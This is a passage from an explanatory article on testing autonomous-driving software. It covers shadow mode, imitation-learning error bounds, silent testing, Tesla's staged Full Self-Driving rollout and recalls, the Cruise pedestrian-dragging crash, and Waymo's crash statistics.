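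| Length of drive | Steps | Expected errors while the expert drives | Expected wrong steps if the software drives and never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds doubles the errors in the log but nearly quadruples the worst-case loss.

Shadow mode can at best measure $\varepsilon$, the software's error rate in situations that a human driver reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states that software with that error rate may make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps in the situations it reaches by itself. Two systems with the same score in shadow mode could therefore drive very differently.

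This is a worst case, and real driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that drifts 10 centimetres can normally steer back. But according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better proof could lower the $T^2$ in this bound for software that simply copies recorded actions.

The usual remedy is to let the software act during training. In a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the software acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that results, and the software also trains on those examples. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger replaces $T^2$ with $\mu T$ if mistakes are recoverable, where $\mu$ reflects how much damage a single mistake can do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger has no advantage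 over plain copying in the worst case, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

This remedy isn't possible in shadow mode, because the software never influences where the car goes. Letting it do so on a public road means supervised driving, which exposes people to risk. A simulator avoids that risk, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### VAAFO: simulating what the software would have done

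Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have tried to calculate what shadow mode leaves out. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed the method, called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), and Wang and Winner (2019), in *Overcoming Challenges of Validation Automated Driving and Identification of Critical Scenarios*, developed it in detail. The software under test receives the real car's sensor data and drives a virtual car through a virtual copy of the scene. Weber and colleagues describe four modules:

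1. The trajectory comparison module compares the software's intended path with the path of the real car. If the positions differ by more than a set threshold, it passes the scene on.
2. The world correction module works out what was actually on the road, either in the car or later. It is necessary because a disagreement may come from a perception error, such as an obstacle that was never there, and not from a bad driving decision.
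3. The assessment module calculates how dangerous the virtual car's situation became, using measures such as the time left before a collision, and filters out the harmless scenes.
4. The scenario storage module saves the remaining scenes in a database.

This method works well for the late-braking case. The virtual car rolls 12 metres further than the real one, which triggers the comparison. World correction confirms that the lorry was real, and the assessment shows whether the virtual car would have stopped 8 metres short of it or hit it.

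Once the two cars separate, the sensor readings no longer fit the virtual car because they give distances from the real one. In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang (2021) therefore converts the readings to the virtual car's position. This works for objects that the sensors detected, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who was hidden from the real car and would have been visible from the virtual one.

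Wang also specifies a lifetime for each virtual car and a birth cycle for new ones, to keep them from straying too far from the real car. If each virtual car lasted five seconds and a new one started every second, five would run at once. A short lifetime limits how far errors build up but also hides faults that take longer to develop. The drift of 10 centimetres per second would move a virtual car only half a metre in five seconds, which might not reach the threshold.

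The driver can also be an older automated system instead of a person. This could make the comparison more informative for a small software update, because two similar versions tend to put the car in similar situations.

VAAFO's most questionable assumption is that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording if the software had been driving. Weber and colleagues give an example in which the software's path leads to a virtual collision only because another road user doesn't react. The assessment module then wrongly classifies the software as dangerous, and engineers have to remove such cases by hand. In the lane-change example, the faster car would drive into the virtual one after three seconds, even if a real driver would have braked.

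Another method avoids some of these false alarms by using short-term models to simulate how surrounding vehicles behave. Weber and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called adaptive replay-to-sim. It replays recorded traffic, such as drone footage, until the software's path differs too much from the original driver's. Models then control the other road users, so they can react to the software. Drone footage also shows people the car's sensors would have missed. But the method needs a realistic simulation of those sensors, and its results are only as reliable as its models of road users.

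The published tests show that silent testing can find faults. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) demonstrated VAAFO on two simulated cases and one real one. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) applied silent testing to lane-marking detection software and found cases in which the software failed on deliberately misleading images. The 2024 paper also described staged pedestrian crossings of varying danger. Running several virtual cars from different starting positions uncovered more unsafe situations, particularly ones in which the sensors were prone to report objects that weren't there. These demonstrations are too few to estimate what share of dangerous faults the method would miss in ordinary traffic.

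### How well open-loop scores predict driving

To check whether driving models with better open-loop scores also drive better, researchers can score a set of models on recorded data and then let each one drive in a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that a model's prediction error often didn't show how well it drove. Two models with the same error could differ dramatically in their driving. Choosing more suitable test data and a more suitable error measure made the scores considerably better at predicting driving quality.

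*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the analysis with a harder benchmark. The 2018 study had examined only steering and used the correct values for the other controls. The 2025 study covered more of the driving task and created models of widely varying quality by randomly disabling parts of their networks. Besides the success rate, it used a broader measure of driving quality, the Driving Score.

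A correlation of 1 would mean that the open-loop score predicts the Driving Score perfectly, and 0 that it gives no information. QCE and TRE, two measures designed to predict closed-loop success, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, both lower than that of a standard measure of how far the end of the planned path is from the correct position. UWE, a measure introduced in the paper, had the highest correlation at 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure.

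Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves more than half of the variation in driving quality unexplained. If open-loop scores and driving quality both roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the better open-loop score would be the better driver in about 74% of pairs, compared with 57% at a correlation of 0.22 and 50% by chance. The open-loop score is therefore useful for deciding which of twenty candidate versions to test first, but it is weak evidence that a particular version is safe to release.

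The results are better for perception. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors in the same driving system, each on 36 simulated routes. All the open-loop detection scores correlated strongly with how well the car drove. Scores designed around the needs of the planning software correlated less strongly than those based on average precision, a general measure of detection accuracy. According to the paper, the scores are reliable for rough comparisons between models.

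The difference is probably because a detector's output is right or wrong as soon as it is given. A cyclist is there or isn't, whatever the car does next. But whether the car was right to pull out in front of the cyclist depends on what both do over the next few seconds.

All of these experiments treat driving in a simulator as the correct answer, but simulators can also mislead. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulator can create false confidence if its world is easier than the real one, or false alarms if it produces failures that would not happen on a road. They reviewed 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality, and found that only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, software behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They also cite research in which the inputs that caused failures in open-loop tests differed from those that did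 so in closed-loop tests. This mismatch is a more serious problem for shadow mode than a poor ranking, because engineers use shadow mode to decide which scenes to investigate.

### Judging whether a takeover was necessary

When a safety driver takes over from the software, we can't observe what would have happened without the takeover. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating this, called parallel deduction. At the moment of the takeover, the test platform copies the scene into a traffic simulator, where the software continues driving and the simulated traffic can respond to it.

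In one set of statistics, drivers initiated 77% of takeovers themselves, without any system failure prompting them. Some of these takeovers may still have been necessary, since the figure would also include a driver who grabs the wheel because the software has missed a pedestrian.

The paper demonstrates the method on one takeover. A car was turning left across oncoming traffic at a T-junction when the safety operator took over and slowed down to let an oncoming vehicle pass at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the software went first and braked less than the operator had, while the oncoming vehicle slowed to give way. Cui and colleagues conclude that the takeover was inappropriate.

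That conclusion depends on the simulated driver giving way, which the real driver never had to do. Another test in the same paper used different driving software in a similar left-turn conflict. The researchers made the oncoming vehicle speed up from 9 to 12 km/h to claim the right of way, and the software failed to yield. If the oncoming driver at the T-junction had behaved like that, the operator might have been right to step in.

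Cui and colleagues compared their platform with real test drives. Across five types of manoeuvre, the simulated and real trajectories had correlations of 0.985 to 0.993. This is good evidence that the simulated vehicles move realistically, but much weaker evidence that the simulator correctly predicts whether an impatient driver will give way. A stronger test would use the simulator to predict the responses of many real drivers in recorded conflicts and count how often it gets them wrong.

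Parallel deduction would be more reliable if engineers simulated each takeover with a range of plausible drivers instead of one. If the software avoided a collision with 99 of 100 drivers, the takeover was probably unnecessary. If it avoided a collision with only 60, the operator made a sensible decision, even if there would have been no collision that day.

### The faults that shadow mode can find

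Shadow mode works best for finding perception faults, because the rest of the drive often shows whether the software was right. Suppose the software would have braked for a dark patch under a bridge. The driver carries on, and two seconds later the car passes over the spot without hitting anything. Shadow mode can record a common fault like this 100 times without causing any sudden stops in traffic, while collecting the same evidence with the software in control could require 100 of them.

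The silent comparison also works well for checking predictions about other road users, such as the cut-ins Karpathy described, and for detecting late reactions to stationary obstacles. In both cases, the software's choice would not have changed the fact that engineers check it against.

Merging, turning across traffic and getting through a narrow street are harder to judge. Shadow mode can show where the software would have acted differently from the driver, but engineers have to recreate those scenes in a simulator or on a test track to learn whether the software's choice was dangerous.

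Some faults leave little or no trace in the log, such as a slow drift out of the lane or a poor choice of lane that causes trouble only a minute later. The log also can't show a delay between the software's command and the brakes, because the command never reaches the brakes. A clean log is therefore not enough to justify putting the software in control. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* that the move from silent testing to actual operation needs its own safety argument, and that Tesla has given no information about one.

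Shadow mode also can't test how well people supervise the software, because the person driving has to watch the road anyway. The log does not show whether the same person would still be watching after the software had driven for a month without a mistake.

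## Tesla's staged beta release of Full Self-Driving

In October 2020, Tesla began letting its city-driving software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, control customers' cars on public roads under a driver's supervision. Tesla first gave it to employees and a few selected owners, then to owners who scored well on a measure of careful driving, and in November 2022 to every buyer in North America who asked for it. The release let Tesla observe the consequences of the software's decisions, which shadow mode had not shown.

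### From hundreds of cars to hundreds of thousands

Tesla sent out the first release on 20 October 2020. In March 2021, it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the programme had 824 participants, 753 of them employees. The same month, Musk gave a figure of about 2,000 owners.

The best figures for the later stages come from recalls, because US carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, how many cars each recall affects. A recall for a software fault usually requires only a remote update.

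| Date | Who could use the beta | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Employees and selected owners | 824 participants |
| October 2021 | Also owners with near-perfect Safety Scores | 11,704 cars |
| January 2022 | More owners with high Safety Scores | 53,822 cars |
| September 2022 | Owners with Safety Scores of 80 or more | About 160,000 users |
| February 2023 | Every North American buyer who asked | 362,758 cars |

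The three car counts come from recall filings and cover only the United States. The last count includes some cars that had not yet installed the software. The figure of 160,000 comes from Tesla and includes Canada.

The programme grew about fourteenfold between March and October 2021, then another thirtyfold by February 2023. Bishop and colleagues' argument for widening a release in steps assumes that conditions stay the same, but each step of Tesla's programme also admitted drivers the company had excluded from the previous one.

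Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the software's name in 2024. In December 2026, Musk put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

### The Safety Score

From September 2021, owners who wanted the beta had to let Tesla monitor their driving and give them a Safety Score out of 100. In October, Tesla first admitted owners who had kept a perfect score for seven days and at least 100 miles.

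Tesla published the formula. It starts with an estimate of how many collisions the driver would have per million miles:

$$C = 0.683 \times 1.0145^{w} \times 1.127^{b} \times 1.020^{t} \times 1.0014^{f} \times 1.317^{d}$$

- $w$ is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles.
- $b$ is the percentage of braking time in which the driver braked hard, meaning at more than 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity.
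- $t$ is the percentage of turning time in which the driver turned sharply.
- $f$ is the percentage of time behind other cars that the driver spent less than one second from the car in front.
- $d$ is 1 if Autopilot shut itself off because the driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise.

The score is then $115.38 - 22.53\,C$. A driver with none of these events has a $C$ of 0.683 and a score of 100. If 3% of the braking is hard, the score falls to 93. A single forced shutdown of Autopilot, with no other events, lowers the score from 100 to 95.

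Tesla's formula predicts 1.57 collisions per million miles for a driver with a score of 80, or 2.3 times the figure for a score of 100. By that estimate, the drivers Tesla admitted when it lowered the threshold to 80 in September 2022 could be more than twice as likely to crash as the first group.

Four of the five measures concern how someone drives by hand. Only the forced shutdown concerns how well they supervise software, which is a different skill. The score could also reward the wrong behaviour, since a driver loses points for braking hard at a traffic light but not for speeding through as it turns red.

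Choosing careful drivers is a sensible way to limit harm in the first stage, but their crash rate is a poor guide to the crash rate when everyone has the software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. Testers who catch 999 out of 1,000 mistakes would crash once every 10 million miles. With the same software, drivers who catch 99 out of 100 would crash once every million miles, ten times as often.

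Careful testers can still find faults. In this example, 1,000 testers driving 500 miles each would correct about 50 mistakes, with only a 5% chance of a crash. Tesla could learn a lot by examining those corrections, but very little from the absence of crashes.

### People who had not agreed to take part

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), drivers had to acknowledge that they were responsible for supervising the beta before first using it. A beta tester's mistake could also kill pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers, who had no choice about taking part, may never have heard of the test and usually couldn't tell that software was driving the car next to them. In a drug trial, by contrast, the volunteers who take the drug bear most of the risk and can refuse.

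The Safety Score gave these people some indirect protection by keeping out the most reckless drivers, but that protection weakened as Tesla lowered the threshold. Tesla also set no geofence to limit where testers could use the beta, so even a small group of them could expose people in many towns to it.

### How three faults came to light

| Fault | In customers' cars since | How it came to light | Cars recalled or under investigation | Known crashes |
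|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and braking in version 10.3 | 23 October 2021 | Customers reported it the next morning | 11,704 | None |
| Rolling through stop signs | 20 October 2020 | NHTSA raised it with Tesla in January 2022 | 53,822 | None |
| Late or missing warnings in poor visibility | Mid-2021 | Crash reports led to an investigation in October 2024 | 2.4 million at first | Nine, one of them fatal |

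Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes the first fault. Tesla sent version 10.3 to its testers late on a Saturday. The software could break the connection between two chips in the car's computer when the car woke from a low-power state, such as the one it uses when parked while its cameras monitor its surroundings. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles, so some cars gave false collision warnings or braked suddenly without cause, which put them at risk of being hit from behind.

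Customers began to report the problem on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled pending installations and returned some cars to older software. It also temporarily switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. By that evening, its engineers could reliably reproduce the fault and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

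In December, Tesla revised the number of cars to 11,728 and disclosed that it had received 39 customer reports over the two days, or one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a group of 824 cars would have produced two or three reports, perhaps enough for Tesla to notice the fault. A release to the 362,758 cars of early 2023 would have produced about 1,200 reports but put 31 times as many cars at risk.

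Tesla could probably have avoided the fault. Its engineers reproduced it within a day, so a routine test of waking a parked car and driving it in traffic might have exposed it before release. Tesla recalled the cars even though it had already updated nearly all of them. According to InsideEVs, NHTSA had earlier reminded carmakers that a remote update for a dangerous defect requires a recall notice.

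Tesla designed the first beta release to allow rolling stops. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the software could take a car through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The driver had to have enabled the option, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and visibility had to be good. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

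The rolling-stop feature remained for 15 months while the beta spread to 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or field reports of a problem. This isn't surprising, because the drivers had enabled the option and the car was doing what they expected. NHTSA discussed the feature with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. Tesla's web page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, which overstates Tesla's initiative given that timing.

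Musk said "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). He had a point, because a car at 5.6 mph can stop in about half a metre once it brakes hard. But it brakes only if the software or the driver detects the danger, and the feature relied on the software to detect every cyclist. A year without a known crash doesn't rule out a rare failure of that kind, and Tesla did not disclose how many rolling stops its cars had made. Tesla and NHTSA also disagreed about what the car should do at a stop sign, which more testing could not have settled.

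### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in which this software may have failed. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only just before impact.

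One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, killed someone. Under a standing order, carmakers must report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use. Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on better detection the next day. It later estimated that the better detection might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four such reports. By then, every buyer in North America had been able to use the software for nearly two years. The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports, and Tesla said the delays came from a data-collection problem that it had since fixed.

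A small stage would probably have missed this fault. Full Self-Driving covered 1.9 billion miles in the first ten months of 2025 alone, so nine crashes over several years is fewer than one per 200 million miles. At that rate, even 100 million miles of staged testing would have had about a 60% chance of producing no such crash. The fault is similar in this way to the rare one in the two-fault example.

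Tesla could have found this fault before it caused a crash. When sunlight blinds a camera and the software loses track of the car ahead, that car usually reappears a few seconds later. Engineers could have used shadow mode to check for this pattern.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked why a 2024 update had changed the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the investigation was still open in the autumn.

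Outsiders can learn little from the public file. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the file's 55 documents were either redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. Federal records of newer cases are also redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three fatal crashes in these records. The records list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as in use during each crash but do not establish that the system caused it.

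### Traffic violations after wide release

Two months after the beta became available to every North American buyer, NHTSA raised four more concerns. The software could drive through a junction late in a yellow light, stop too briefly at a stop sign, respond poorly to a change in the speed limit, or go straight from a turn-only lane. According to Carsales' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles* (2023), NHTSA had found problems in its own tests.

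Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed in February 2023 to recall all 362,758 cars and update the software. As with the rolling stops, it made the change because the agency objected. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries. The oldest claim was from May 2019, 17 months before the beta began, so at least that one must have concerned something else.

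In October 2025, NHTSA began a wider investigation, set out in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars had driven through red lights, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Others had moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In several incidents, drivers had little warning or time to intervene.

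The file also lists new cases of cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Either the 2023 update did not fully fix the earlier fault, or later software brought it back.

Electrek (2026) reported that the count had reached 80 by December 2025, made up of 62 driver complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 media accounts. NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed records that month and later gave it until 13 April 2026 to supply part of them. The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed this investigation by December 2026.

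### Do more supervisors find faults faster?

Tesla argues for wide supervised use on the grounds that a large fleet will encounter situations a small test team never would. In a post quoted in NHTSA's July request, the company claimed that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that Full Self-Driving can therefore react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare".

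The first part is true of ordinary driving, but a person drives most of those miles. In the first ten months of 2025, Full Self-Driving covered about 6 million miles a day in North America, so half a million miles took it about two hours. That is still an enormous test, but when the software handles a rare situation badly, someone has to recognise that it did.

The traffic-violation investigation gives Tesla's case some support. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which a few hundred testers spread across the country might never have visited. Tesla has since taken action there. Of the first 44 driver complaints, 41 involved no crash, so drivers could report dangerous behaviour before it hurt anyone.

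The visibility investigation shows the opposite pattern, with nine crashes and no consumer complaints. A driver will notice if the car runs a red light, but it's much harder to notice that the cameras can no longer see the road, because the car keeps driving normally until it needs to react to something. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits or that they needed to act.

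The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Drivers tend to report sudden braking because it annoys and frightens them. Yet NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

An attentive driver can correct a fault so smoothly that nobody investigates it. The car can record the takeover, but the work on parallel deduction showed that drivers often take over when the software hasn't failed, so engineers have to work out which takeovers prevented a crash. Tesla doesn't publish how many takeovers it reviews or how it classifies them.

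Inattention causes the opposite problem, and it can get worse as the software improves. Suppose engineers cut the rate of dangerous mistakes from one in 10,000 miles to one in 100,000. If drivers relax and go from missing one mistake in 1,000 to missing one in 100, the crash rate stays at one per 10 million miles. Most of the benefit would go to the driver, who can pay less attention, and people outside the car would be no safer.

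Tesla has sometimes encouraged drivers to relax. When someone asked whether they could text while using version 14.2.1, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but the investigators have not confirmed that it was active.

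On balance, wide supervised use finds more faults, but mostly those that a driver can see and recognise as mistakes. A larger group mainly finds these sooner, and a small group of careful drivers can find the common ones with far less exposure. For faults that drivers cannot see or correct in time, a larger group mostly increases the number of crashes Tesla can learn from.

The early stages clearly caught only one of the faults in NHTSA's files, the false braking in version 10.3. That fault was frequent, obvious to the driver and new, so Tesla could compare the latest version with the one before. The rolling stops went unchallenged through several stages because Tesla had designed the software to make them. The 2023 recall, the traffic violations and the crashes in poor visibility all came after the software had reached every buyer who wanted it.

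Tesla still releases new versions in steps. In November 2026, it gave version 15 to members of its early-access programme, with a wider release planned for December. The update made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not defined the measure or the baseline.

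Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that drivers would struggle to notice the new version's improvement on any single drive because it shows up only over millions of miles. A decline in safety would be just as hard to notice. Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles with the system in use. To show with 95% confidence that a new version is no worse, early testers would need to drive about 18 million miles without a major collision. If 10,000 testers each drove 30 miles a day with the system on, that would take 60 days, about twice as long as Tesla planned to wait.

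## Driverless services inside limited areas: Waymo and Cruise

Tesla chose which customers could test its software but let them use it on almost any road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), instead removed the driver and restricted where and when their cars could go. Because no one on board supervises these cars, their crash records are much better evidence about the software itself, although remote staff still advise the cars in difficult situations.

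### What a geofence limits

Operators usually combine a geofence with limits on speed, weather and hours. Cruise's first permit to charge for driverless rides, issued in June 2022, covered selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and excluded heavy rain and fog.

These limits keep total mileage low and make crashes less severe, since a car at 30 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 60. They also let engineers check a fixed set of junctions and lane markings in advance.

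A geofence does not control what other people do inside it, so a car confined to ten streets can still meet a drunk driver or a child running out from behind a van. A geofence also does not prevent a software update from introducing a fault on streets that the cars have driven safely for years.

Tight limits can also hide faults. Robotaxis that operate only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. will almost never meet a school bus, so a million incident-free miles at night are no evidence that they would stop for one.

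### The steps to a driverless service

When Cruise was expanding, a company needed permits from two California agencies to offer driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles issued one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, meaning use by the public. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, issued a pilot permit for free driverless rides and a deployment permit for paid ones.

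The early stages involved little driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports about 1 million driverless pilot miles for Waymo. Cruise had half a million pilot miles and about a quarter of a million deployment miles. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours.

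The same study found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, though that record reflects the safety driver as well as the software.

Waymo enters each new city in stages. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes the plan for Madrid, where human drivers will first map the streets and specialists will then test the cars, with a commercial service possible later. In American cities, Waymo has typically added a stage in which the cars carry only employees, with nobody at the wheel.

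The specialist can correct mistakes caused by unfamiliar signs or road layouts. In the employee stage, Waymo tests the car without that correction and does not carry paying customers until it has seen the results. This does not protect pedestrians and other drivers, who face the full risk as soon as the specialist gets out.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) and a review by the engineering firm Exponent, covered in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, explain how a robotaxi in San Francisco came to drag a pedestrian:

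1. A person driving a Nissan next to the robotaxi hit a pedestrian. The impact threw her onto the ground directly in front of the robotaxi.
2. The robotaxi moved to the right and braked hard, but still hit her.
3. It came to a stop. Its collision-detection software then had to choose between staying still and pulling over, which Cruise had made the usual response so that a damaged car would not block traffic.
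4. The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.
5. Because of an error in its estimated location, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.
6. The car moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, causing severe injuries. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

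Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, and the recall concerned what the car did next. The software made it pull over while a person was underneath. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

### The chance of finding the fault earlier

The recall covered driverless software going back to 26 October 2021, so the fault may have been in Cruise's cars for nearly two years. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

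The company had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. The table gives the chance of at least one such collision over three distances, calculated as in the two-fault example. The first distance is the combined pilot and deployment mileage in the 2024 study, and the last is Waymo's driverless mileage up to June 2026, for comparison.

| Driverless miles | Chance at one per 10 million miles | Chance at one per 100 million miles |
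|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| 271 million | Over 99.9% | 93% |

A company with this fault would therefore have had at least a 61% chance of reaching 5 million miles without discovering it, and would have kept adding cars in the meantime.

After the crash, Cruise used its own driving data and simulations to estimate that such a collision would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash itself is evidence for the more frequent end of that range, because a collision within 5 million miles was about eight times as likely at one per 10 million miles as at one per 100 million.

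Cruise could have found the fault through simulation as well as through more driving. After the crash, it simulated similar situations to work out when the car would wrongly pull over. Its engineers could have run such simulations in 2021 if they had thought of a person lying in front of the car. They would have needed to test what the car does after a collision as thoroughly as how it avoids one.

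The review took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash and two days after California suspended its driverless permit. The recall covered only 950 copies of the software, so the small fleet limited the danger during the investigation.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise met state, city and federal officials the day after the crash. According to Fortune (2024), the company told some regulators in early communications that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her.

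Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in several meetings. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging properly, and Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts". Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

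That finding warranted caution. The law scholar Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report omitted GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) records that Cruise restarted supervised driving in May 2024. In December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and shifted its automation work to driver assistance for its own cars.

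The episode exposed a weakness in California's permit steps. A regulator can halt an expansion after a bad result only if it learns of the result, and the company seeking to expand usually holds the video of what happened.

### Waymo's crash record

The main study of Waymo's safety, by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. It covers 56.7 million "rider-only" miles, meaning those without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

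For Waymo's crashes, they used the reports that federal rules require. Waymo explains on its safety page how they calculated the human rates:

- They counted police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways.
- They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a city centre may have far more crashes per mile than a suburb.
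- They raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. They made no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study, at 7.1 million miles, had already found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury.

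The smaller study covered too few miles to show much about serious injuries. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.5 in 7.1 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 22% chance of no such crashes over that distance. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 12 in 56.7 million miles, which is enough to detect a large reduction.

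Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes over that distance, compared with a benchmark of about 58. The table shows crashes with any reported injury.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
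| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

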